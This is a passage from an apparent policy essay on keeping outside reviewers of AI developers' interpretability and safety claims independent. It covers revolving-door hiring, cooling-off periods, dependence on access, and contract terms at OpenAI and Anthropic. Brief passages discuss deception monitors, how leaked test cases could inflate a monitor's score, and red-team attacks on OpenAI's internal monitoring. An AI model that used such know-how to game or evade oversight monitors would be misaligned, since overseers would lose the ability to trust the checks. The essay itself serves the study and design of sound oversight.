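Developers also fund and mentor outside researchers. In 2023 OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for alignment research, including interpretability. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays outsiders to work on safety projects with mentoring from its staff.

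Two of the field's best-known papers, both published by Anthropic in 2022, allow a small check on how close outside researchers are to the developer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* studied the parts of a model that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* examined how small networks store more features than they have neurons. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the papers and printed their comments alongside them.

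Seven outsiders commented. One was a research scientist at DeepMind who later co-founded Goodfire, and two were on OpenAI's alignment team. The others were a researcher and an intern at Redwood Research, a master's student in Amsterdam, and a scholar at an Oxford institute. The student later joined Google DeepMind and the intern joined Anthropic, so at least five of the seven worked for a frontier developer then or later.

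The seven commenters are a tiny, non-random sample, since Anthropic had already discussed early results with them. Their comments were still useful. Several had rerun experiments and got similar results, and the networks in the superposition paper were small enough that any sceptical reader could do the same. The commenters' ties to developers did little harm in this case, but such ties would matter much more for a closed model, where nobody else can rerun the test.

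### Does hoping for a job make a reviewer lenient?

Credit ratings provide some of the most direct evidence. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before the move, these analysts' ratings of their future employers became more favourable than the ratings other agencies gave the same companies at the same time. The average shift was a fraction of one notch on a scale of about twenty, so it would rarely make a weak company look strong. The researchers found no sign that these analysts inflated ratings for the other companies they covered.

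Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found a similar pattern among US patent examiners, who were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the application came from a law firm that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms where they might have wanted to work. Examining a patent is more like interpretability review than rating a bond is, because patent examiners and interpretability reviewers both have to judge whether a technical claim goes beyond the evidence.

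The opposite view is that being strict impresses employers and is a good way to get hired. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested this by following the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. Measures of toughness included the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered and whether criminal proceedings followed. Lawyers who later left for private law firms were on the whole tougher than those who stayed, although lawyers based in Washington, DC showed some signs of leniency.

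Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) reached a compatible result in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They used a large collection of public CVs to track moves between US bank regulators and private employers, and compared these moves with the number of enforcement actions regulators took in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. This fits the idea that banks pay for people who understand strict rules. But the study compares states and years, so it can't rule out favours by individual examiners.

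Employers' interests probably explain much of the disagreement. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is tough, so an aggressive SEC lawyer doesn't hurt a future employer. A patent firm looks better when its applications succeed. The rating analysts went to work for companies they had rated, which benefited from higher ratings.

A reviewer who hopes to join the developer is in much the same position as the rating analyst. One who hopes to join a rival reviewing organisation or an insurer is more like the SEC lawyer, because those employers have more use for someone who finds faults.

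The skills argument still partly holds when the developer is the future employer. Its interpretability researchers may well want to hire a reviewer who noticed that the deception feature disappears under a new seed. Kempf (2020) found in *The Job Rating Game* that investment banks were more likely to hire Moody's analysts whose ratings had been accurate. But a candidate can show skill in the technical appendix and still be lenient toward the developer in the summary. A clever new test impresses the research team, while writing that "the evidence does not support this claim" mostly causes trouble for the people who announce the model. Whoever edits a review should therefore check that the summary is as critical as the appendix.

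### Job talks during a review

METR disclosed that an evaluator on its Anthropic assessment was in job talks with Anthropic, and Bak-Coleman uses this as his first example of a loophole. Such talks must be common in a small field with very high salaries, so the case is unusual mainly because METR disclosed it.

The disclosure matters more because METR's team was so small that one person may have done much of the work. To judge the effect, a reader would want to know when the talks began, which interviews the evaluator led, which conclusions they drafted and who checked those.

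The professional code for accountants in the United States has a stricter rule. An audit team member who is considering a job with the client must promptly tell the firm and leave the audit until they have turned the job down or stopped seeking it. The firm then considers whether someone should review the work they have already done. Similarly, it is a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job.

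An interpretability reviewer can easily copy this rule. From first contact until publication, nobody on the team discusses a job with the developer, and the developer tells its recruiters and team leads not to raise the subject. If someone raises it anyway, the reviewer reports the conversation within two days. A team member who wants to pursue the job leaves the review, and a colleague redoes that person's judgments, starting with the choice of test cases.

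Both sides need to make the promise because a casual remark can influence a reviewer as much as a job offer. If a research lead tells a reviewer over lunch, "You should really be working here", the remark would not appear on a form that records offers.

But a reviewer can intend throughout the review to apply for a job with the developer, say nothing about it, and apply the day after publication. This is the main argument for also requiring a waiting period after the review.

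### When a reviewer joins the developer

Someone who leaves a reviewing organisation for a developer can also affect later reviews. They know how their old colleagues test, and those colleagues may trust them too much.

In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) looked for the first effect by examining companies in the late 1990s that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. These companies had larger abnormal accruals than others and were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found the same kinds of warning sign where auditors sold more non-audit services.

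The study can't show that the former partners caused this, because companies with complicated accounts may both have larger accruals and prefer to hire people who already know their books. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found little evidence that companies that hired finance and accounting executives straight from their auditor managed earnings more than comparable companies did. The evidence that people are lenient with former colleagues is therefore weaker than the evidence on people who are about to change jobs.

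The KPMG case shows much more clearly what a new employee can bring from a former employer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects US audit firms by checking some of their audits for faults, and KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 the firm hired a member of the board's inspection staff, who took confidential documents with him, including information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Within days of his arrival, his new superiors asked him about the plans.

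A second inspector passed him information while seeking a job at KPMG, then joined the firm too. A third, who also wanted a job there, stayed at the board and leaked its later inspection lists. KPMG partners used the lists to recheck audits they expected inspectors to examine. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported receiving advance warning of an inspection. KPMG dismissed five partners and one other employee, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

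An interpretability reviewer has secrets of the same kind, such as its unpublished test prompts and the control behaviours it plans to use. Suppose a monitor catches 60 per cent of spontaneous lies, and the reviewer tests it on 100 of them. If the developer learns 50 of the cases in advance and adjusts the monitor to catch all 50, the score rises to 80 per cent (the 50 known cases plus 30 of the unknown ones), even if the monitor is no better at catching any other lie.

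A waiting period would have dealt with only part of the KPMG scheme, because two of the three people leaked information while they still worked for the board. It would be more useful for the reviewer to limit each employee to the test cases they need, cut off their access once they start looking for a job at the developer, and write new cases whenever someone leaves to work there. Writing new cases would take perhaps a few weeks, and the reviewer would eventually have to replace the old ones anyway.

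### Whom a waiting period should bind

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets the best-known cooling-off period. An audit firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. SEC rules extend this to other people who oversee the company's financial reporting. A former auditor can still take one of these jobs, but the company then has to find a new audit firm.

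Copying this rule exactly would let a developer get rid of a strict reviewer by hiring one of its senior people, since that would disqualify the whole organisation. Companies can usually replace their auditors without doing this, and other large audit firms can take over, but an AI developer might have only two or three qualified reviewers to choose from.

In the US, a senior bank examiner who had continuing responsibility for a bank for at least two months in their last year of government service can't accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. An examiner who breaks this rule can be fined and banned from working in the industry. Developers can't easily avoid the comparison with bank examiners, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors who work alongside employees as a precedent when he committed the company to embedded evaluators. Gyges quotes the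 passage.

No such law covers AI reviewers. Contracts are a poor substitute in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, because the state won't enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. Two organisations that simply agree not to hire each other's staff can also break competition law. Anyone writing a cooling-off clause in California needs a lawyer, and the clause may not bind the individual at all.

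A contract can probably still set consequences for the review if the developer hires one of the reviewers. When an analyst leaves a US rating agency for a company they helped to rate, the agency must recheck the ratings they worked on in the previous year and correct any that the conflict influenced. For interpretability, if the developer hires a team member within a year of publication, the contract could require someone else to repeat that person's main judgments at the developer's expense. The developer couldn't cite the review as independent until the result was public. Reviewers would remain free to change jobs, but the developer would have less reason to hire a critic to end a review.

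OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments now include "conflict disclosures & cool off periods", according to its November 2026 announcement. This is an advance on OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which set out principles on confidentiality, access and pay and quoted excerpts from its contracts on publication rights, but did not address job moves between OpenAI and its testers.

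The value of a cooling-off clause depends on whether it binds the assessor, the developer or both, whether it covers consulting as well as employment, and when it starts. A one-year period that starts on the first day of a four-month assignment, the length of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, leaves only eight months after the work ends. The period should start when the report is published, since arguments over wording and redactions can continue until then.

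### When the reviewer hires from the developer

Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods both for people who move from the developer to the review team and for those who move the other way. The rule is harder to set for people who come from the developer, because they are often the most useful members of the team. They know which internal logs exist and which questions the developer's staff would prefer not to answer.

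Former employees don't always favor the developer. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the company's embedded assessments unacceptable. Someone who resigned over safety may have the opposite bias from someone who left on good terms and still attends the company's parties. A register that lists only their past employment wouldn't show this difference.

Suppose 60 people in the world are qualified to do a review, and 4 of them leave the developer each year and remain available for outside work. A bar that lasts $T$ years then excludes

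$$E = 4T$$

people at any time. If the reviewer also bars recent staff of two rival developers, and 4 qualified people leave each of those every year, the number triples:

| Length of the bar | Excluded, one developer | Share of the 60 | Excluded, all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 7% | 12 |
| 2 years | 8 | 13% | 24 |
| 5 years | 20 | 33% | 60 |

The last figure is an upper limit because some people would work for more than one of these developers and be counted twice. Still, a long bar that covers the whole industry could leave hardly anyone to do the work. A five-year bar on one developer's staff leaves 40 people, but if a quarter of them are free and willing, the reviewer has 10 candidates before excluding anyone with a spouse at the company.

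Each year added to the bar also gives less protection than the one before. In the first year after leaving, a former employee is likely to know the model under review, and their friends at the developer still hold the same jobs. After four years, the developer may have replaced the model several times and much of the team may have left. It seems reasonable to bar people from any review of a former employer for one year, and to bar them permanently from reviewing claims about things they worked on.

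Auditing has a rule that fits the second part well. Someone who moves from a client to its audit firm can't help audit any period in which they worked for the client, however long ago they left. In interpretability, that period would run from the start of the model's training to the last experiment behind the claim. A person who left the developer during that time couldn't work on that review, but could join a review of the next model once their year was over.

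Someone also has to decide who applies these rules. Transluce's pilot agreement requires OpenAI's approval for the staff who will work at OpenAI's offices, and lets OpenAI screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reasons to check for spies and for people who are about to join a competitor. But it could also claim that a former employee who is a well-known critic has a conflict of interest. The reviewing organisation should do its own screening first, and report how many people the developer turned down and why.

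### Recusal, silence about jobs, and selling shares

Recusal is the easiest remedy when someone else can do the work. OpenAI recently appointed Paul Christiano, who had led the US government's safety testing of advanced models, as a director of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company. fnnews (2026) reports that he still advises a safety office in the Commerce Department and will recuse himself from government work related to OpenAI, including model evaluations.

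This deals with the most obvious conflict, but a recusal from work "related to OpenAI" might not cover an evaluation of Anthropic or Google, and a director of OpenAI has an interest in how its rivals do. The recusal also covers only his government work. What he learned there about how officials test models could help OpenAI, as inspection plans helped KPMG, and only a promise on the OpenAI side would cover that. Nothing suggests that he has passed on anything confidential.

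Recusal can also be hard to carry out in a team of three. If the person who withdraws was the only one able to retrain a dictionary, colleagues may keep asking them for advice informally. Naming a substitute before the review begins takes little effort and avoids this.

Selling shares solves a narrower problem. Former employees of a private developer often can't sell when they want to, because the company may require its approval or allow sales only once or twice a year. US government officials who have to sell assets because of a conflict can often defer the tax, but private reviewers can't. Anyone who can't sell before the review starts should not take part in it.

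The prospect of a job at the developer may also be a bigger temptation than owning its shares. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer owns $2 million of the developer's shares, and a harsh report would lower their price by 1 per cent, costing her $20,000. Her colleague owns no shares but hopes for a job at the developer that would pay him $400,000 a year more for at least three years. If the same report would cut his chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, it would cost him at least $120,000 in expected earnings. A policy that required her to sell her shares but placed no requirements on him would address only the smaller conflict.

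The comparison can go the other way if the review might delay a stock market listing or a major release, since the effect on the price could then be far more than 1 per cent. If strictness impresses the people hiring, he could expect to lose nothing by it, or even to gain. A reviewer can't know in advance which case applies, so it needs both rules.

The conditions attached to a former employee's equity can matter more than its value. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and released former employees from most of these agreements. A former employee still bound by such an agreement couldn't publish a negative review without breaking it. Reviewers should ask new colleagues for every agreement they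 signed on leaving a developer, and check each one for clauses on criticism as well as confidentiality.

### Reviewers who learned from the people they review

These rules don't cover a reviewer who has no shares in the developer, no friends there and no wish to work there, but who learned interpretability from its papers. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014) argues that US financial regulators came to share the banking industry's view of markets partly because they identified with its people, respected their status and moved in the same networks, which could happen without any regulator expecting a reward. Kwak interprets events rather than measuring capture, and capture is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake that nearly everyone made.

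The equivalent in interpretability is an assumption that everyone involved finds too obvious to test. For example, a reviewer may assume that if the entries in a dictionary look meaningful, the dictionary has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues, a group of academics, tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained dictionaries on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the entries' standard automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models.

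This shows that a good interpretability score is weak evidence on its own, and that a reviewer should also ask for the score on an untrained copy of the model. Dictionaries of trained models may still be meaningful, since even a random network passes on some of the structure in its input text.

Brain imaging had a similar problem. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a common analysis showed apparent brain activity. The signal disappeared once they corrected for the thousands of separate places they had tested. A statistician or neuroscientist who knows this study might be quicker than an interpretability specialist to ask how many features the developer searched before finding the one for deception.

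Specialists who share the same training can still change their minds, though. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, including a test in which simpler detectors were better at spotting harmful requests, and announced that it would give the method lower priority. The team had earlier put a great deal of work into a large public set of sparse autoencoders. But shared training may delay such changes of mind, and a review often lasts only a few weeks.

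Every interpretability review should include at least one person whose training, funding and past jobs all came from outside AI developers. A statistician, a neuroscientist or an expert on psychological measurement could fill this role. This person will need a specialist to explain the tools and will raise some objections that researchers in the field answered years ago, which takes time and can be irritating.

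The reviewer should give the outsider a definite job so that they do more than politely observe. Before anyone runs a test, the outsider could write down what result would count against the claim and choose the controls, such as an untrained model or a set of unrelated features. If the outsider still disagrees with the verdict at the end, the published report should include their reasons.

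## Stop future access from becoming a reward

An interpretability reviewer who takes no fee from the developer, owns none of its shares and doesn't want a job there may still depend on its continuing consent to see its models, data and staff. This access dependence can influence a reviewer without any threat. A reviewer who knows that the developer chooses whom to invite can work out that a harsh report might mean losing future access.

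### How an unpaid reviewer comes to depend on the developer

Reviewers' dependence on developers begins with access for research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and 12 of them were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Interpretability reviewers have even less choice, because paying customers can often test how a closed model behaves but can't record its activations.

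A reviewer's standing can also come to depend on access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing is meaningful only if evaluators have the same access as employees. That may well be right, since some serious problems arise long before a model's release. But an organisation that holds this view has little to offer unless a developer grants it that access.

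Grants can depend on access too. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. One was risk assessment, which it planned to do in partnership with AI companies, so a donor would get little for the money if the companies stopped cooperating. METR's $71 million in recent commitments makes it less vulnerable than a small interpretability lab whose only grant pays for reviewing one developer.

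Future access becomes a reward if developers are less willing to invite their critics back. Nobody has measured this for AI companies, but researchers have studied stock analysts, who publish recommendations on companies and rely on those companies' managers for information. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, found that analysts who issued favourable recommendations went on to forecast more accurately than those who issued unfavourable ones, which suggests that managers were telling them more. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, found that companies were more likely to let favourable analysts ask questions. Analysts could see who got called on, so the companies didn't have to threaten anyone.

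The short record in AI is more encouraging. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticised one of its risk reports. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. OpenAI has since reached a preliminary agreement with METR for another assessment of its monitoring. But a developer may be more grateful to a reviewer who finds a vulnerability it can fix than to one who concludes that a published claim about a deception feature was never justified.

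The best evidence on whether reviewers soften their work to protect their access is a reviewer's own account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models so that METR could assess whether AI agents might set themselves running without permission. Each company could leave silently until it approved non-public information for the report. METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both its decision to let them leave silently and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

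METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice. But readers can't tell whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that favored a company. Borderline claims come up all the time in interpretability reviews. If a deception feature reappears with three out of five new seeds, the reviewer could call it "fairly stable" or "unreliable", and wanting to return next year could easily determine which phrase they choose.

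By contrast, Apollo Research complained publicly during its current pilot at OpenAI that the company had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo still had months of access to lose when it said this, so dependence on access doesn't silence every reviewer. However, a complaint about too little access serves the reviewer's own interests, and it is still unclear how Apollo would handle a damaging finding about a model.

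A developer's choice of whom to invite back can bias the results even if no reviewer changes their standards to keep access. Suppose a developer starts with five strict reviewers and five lenient ones, and each year invites back 60 per cent of the strict reviewers and 90 per cent of the lenient ones. After three rounds, about 77 per cent of the reviewers still invited are lenient.

### Does a developer lose more by dropping a critic?

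Defenders of voluntary access can reply that a developer invites reviewers because it wants people to believe its claims. If it expels one after a bad report, people will assume it has something to hide. A well-known reviewer therefore has some power over the developer, and the two may need each other equally.

The reply works only if outsiders notice. Let $B$ be what another harsh report would cost the developer, $C$ the credibility it would lose if people saw it drop a critic, and $q$ the chance that they see it and draw that conclusion. A developer that cared only about these costs would keep the reviewer when

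$$qC > B$$

Suppose the harsh report would cost the developer $2 million, and expelling the reviewer would cost it $20 million if people noticed. The developer would keep the reviewer only if the chance of people noticing was above 10 per cent. It seems very likely that people would notice if Anthropic expelled METR, since journalists follow the arrangement closely. They might not notice if the reviewer were a four-person interpretability lab that few people have heard of.

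A developer rarely has to expel a reviewer, because it can let a short agreement end and invite someone else. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow their six-week pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. If the second assessment never happens, OpenAI could truthfully say that priorities had changed, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the first report had affected the decision.

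Companies also sometimes accept the bad publicity. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. It said that their browser extension collected data without authorisation, and cited its privacy obligations to the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission publicly rejected that explanation, but Facebook didn't back down. The case shows that a large company can prefer bad publicity to continued scrutiny, but it is only a partial guide to how a developer would treat a reviewer it had invited, because Facebook had never invited these researchers.

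### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

The published terms differ most on how much the reviewer can tell readers about the developer's refusals.

| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, with a follow-up intended | Four months | Ongoing, under Anthropic's September pledge |
| Further access | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
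| Redactions | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance |
| What the reviewer may disclose | What it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions | The conditions and limits of its work | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |

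OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who work on site. If Transluce disagrees with its contact at OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation. It can also go to the committee directly. This appeal process is much better than leaving the decision to the manager whose work is under review, although the committee is still part of OpenAI.

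Transluce doesn't state in its announcement who can end the pilot early or on what grounds. The Anthropic arrangement has a similar weakness, because Dario Amodei described it as a unilateral commitment. Gyges warns that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, and a reviewer has to plan for that possibility even if it never happens.

In the Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but an unfavourable finding isn't enough reason to do so, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are narrower than readers might assume from NPR and EconoTimes, which both mention that OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports.

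Under these terms, an unfavourable finding could still stay private in two ways. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that a deception monitor failed on one of those models, OpenAI and its safety committee would learn about it, but the public wouldn't. The rule also covers favourable results, so it isn't aimed at criticism, but internal models are often the most capable ones.

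Anthropic's terms appear to give METR more protection. The company can't veto METR's reports, and it can redact categories of information that include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to the announcement quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). But when METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic three weeks after the announcement, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR began that work in August, which may be why the broader right applied. Readers should therefore check the terms of the particular review rather than rely on the developer's general announcement.

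Terms can also get worse from one review to the next. In the spring 2026 pilot, the four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Weeks after that report came out, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To its credit, METR disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it.

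Reviewers depend on individual employees as well as on contracts. NPR reports that OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. NPR does not link his dismissal to the evaluators' work. But if the only person who knows where the training logs are leaves, a reviewer can lose weeks of a short pilot, so the agreement should name a second contact.

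### Meta's study of the 2020 election

The closest precedent for these arrangements comes from social media. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected people during the US presidential election. It approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had already led an academic committee on research with Facebook data. Stroud and Tucker picked 15 more academics.

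The project had safeguards that many AI reviewers would want. The academics took no pay from Meta, although the company covered the cost of the research. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, so neither side could drop an inconvenient test unnoticed. The academic lead authors had final control over the papers' content, and Meta could object only on grounds such as privacy or its legal obligations. However, only Meta's staff could work with users' raw data, for privacy reasons.

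The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. One of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023), reports an experiment that replaced some users' normal feeds with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, the change did not significantly affect users' political polarisation, but it showed Facebook users more material from untrustworthy sources.

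Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the project as an independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project shouldn't be a model for future work between companies and academics. In his view, the academics were independent only because Meta permitted it. Meta's staff knew the data and systems far better than the academics did, so they could shape the choices on offer, including which studies came first, without interfering in any result. The academics also couldn't ask for evidence they didn't know existed.

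A dispute in 2024 showed how much this could matter. The feed experiment ran from late September to late December 2020, through the election and its aftermath, when Meta took emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data and found that the share of misinformation in the news that US users saw fell by at least 24 per cent after Meta changed its ranking.

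The change affected the experiment's control group, because those users still had the normal algorithm. Readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's usual ranking protected people from misinformation better than a newest-first feed, when part of the difference may have come from temporary measures that Meta later removed. The original researchers stood by their findings. Their comparison was accurate for the months it covered, and Meta had announced some of the emergency measures at the time. The dispute is about how far the result applies to other periods, and it isn't evidence that Meta rigged the study.

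An interpretability reviewer could have the same problem. Suppose a developer lowers the alarm threshold on its deception monitor halfway through a review because of an unrelated security scare. The monitor catches more lies, the reviewer reports the higher score, and two months later the developer puts the threshold back. The contract should require the developer to freeze the model and monitor under review, or to give the reviewer a dated list of every change.

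The Meta study is weaker evidence that hopes of future access make people lenient. Wagner found no sign that the academics had softened their results, and preregistration would have made that difficult. An interpretability reviewer can also preregister seeds, test cases and control behaviours. But a reviewer on a six-week pilot who has never seen the developer's internal tools may not know enough to write a good plan.

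### Make a critic harder to drop

The most direct remedy is a fixed term that covers several reports. If a contract guarantees three years of access and six reports, the developer can't punish a harsh first report by withholding access for the next five. The reviewer's incentive to be lenient returns towards the end of the term, when both sides start to think about renewal. The United States avoids this with the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and serves a single 15-year term. A developer could likewise agree to one term with no renewal, though 15 years would be too long a commitment in AI.

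A long contract gives a reviewer little protection if the developer can cancel it at will. European Union law lets companies dismiss their auditors only on proper grounds, and it says that disagreements about accounting treatments or audit procedures don't count. An interpretability contract could copy this rule almost word for word. The developer could then remove a reviewer for leaking model weights or hiding a job offer, but not for insisting on five retrained dictionaries or calling a claim unsupported.

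Refusals of access will be hardest to judge when the developer has a plausible reason. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes that they reached no sensitive information. A developer could cite an incident like this out of concern for security or as an excuse, and the reviewer would struggle to prove which. Someone other than the managers responsible for the claim under review should therefore decide on access. Carcello and Neal (2003) found in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* that companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor who had warned that the company might not survive.

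Rules on removal also need a remedy that arrives in time. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a government agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge ruled eight months later that the dismissals were unlawful, but she didn't reinstate the officials. If a developer locked out an interpretability reviewer for eight months, it would probably have replaced the model by the time the reviewer returned. The contract should therefore keep access open during a dispute, unless there is an urgent security risk.

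Public notice costs much less. A U.S. public company that changes its auditor must file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. The company must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements over the past two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. It must also file a letter in which the departing auditor says whether it agrees with the company's account. The rule's main weakness is that the company generally doesn't have to explain why it made the change.

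For interpretability reviews, the developer and reviewer should announce the arrangement when it starts, including its planned end date, and publish a notice within a few days if it ends early or if an intended follow-up doesn't go ahead. The notice should give the reason, and the reviewer should be free to publish its own version. In the example above, this would raise the chance that outsiders notice the critic's removal from perhaps 5 per cent to nearly 100, and the developer would no longer benefit from dropping the critic. METR instead let companies leave silently. That may have been needed to get four companies to take part in a first attempt, but there is less reason to offer it again now that several of them have publicly promised outside review.

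Giving several reviewers the same access would make it harder to reward the friendliest one. The research on stock analysts offers some support for this. In 2000 the United States introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which bars companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before everyone else. Chen and Matsumoto found that analysts with favourable recommendations lost their advantage after the rule took effect. But Mayew's results come from later years, so companies apparently still had smaller ways to favour friendly analysts.

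OpenAI's four assessors have separate assignments, so they don't have equal access. If Transluce and Apollo reported very different impressions of OpenAI's alignment work, readers couldn't tell whether one was more lenient or they had seen different things. Two interpretability reviewers with equal access would get the same model, activations and computing budget, and any extra document given to one would also go to the other. This would roughly double the developer's security burden and the demands on its researchers, so it makes the most sense for claims the developer relies on to justify releasing a model.

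Legal rights to access offer the strongest protection, because the developer no longer decides whether the reviewer comes back. A SecureBio staff member argued for such rights in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, noting that without a government mandate, each lab decides whether to arrange outside tests.

The EU already has such a system for very large online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and funding and can then order the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate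 general-purpose models and require developers to give them access. Those experts work for the Commission, so the Act doesn't give METR or a university lab its own right of access.

Companies can still resist legal requirements to provide access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Interpretability reviewers also need informal help from the developer's researchers, such as hearing which feature dictionaries didn't work. A regulator can order a developer to hand over activations and computing time, but it would have trouble ordering that kind of help. Reviewers will probably still depend on the developer's goodwill for it, even where the law guarantees them access to the model.

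## Decide how long a reviewer may stay

A fixed term of several years protects a reviewer that criticizes the developer from losing its access, but also gives the reviewer time to grow close to the developer. Whoever sets up the review therefore needs to decide when the reviewer has to leave.

### What changes as a reviewer stays

A new reviewer has a lot to learn. For its pilot review of the chemical and biological section of one Anthropic risk report, SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. An interpretability reviewer also has to learn how the developer records activations, which dictionaries didn't work and which researcher can explain why. A reviewer who stays for several years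 already knows this and can notice, for example, that the new test set leaves out the cases where last year's monitor failed.

A reviewer that has worked with the same people for years may stop checking what they say. It may also be reluctant to reverse its own earlier judgments. Suppose that in 2027 it accepted a developer's claim to have found a deception feature, and in 2029 it finds that the feature disappears with a new random seed. If the feature would also have disappeared in 2027, the reviewer has to admit that it missed a fault.

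Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would make it easier for a reviewer to reach a new verdict on a new model, but it wouldn't help a reviewer correct a mistaken verdict on the same model.

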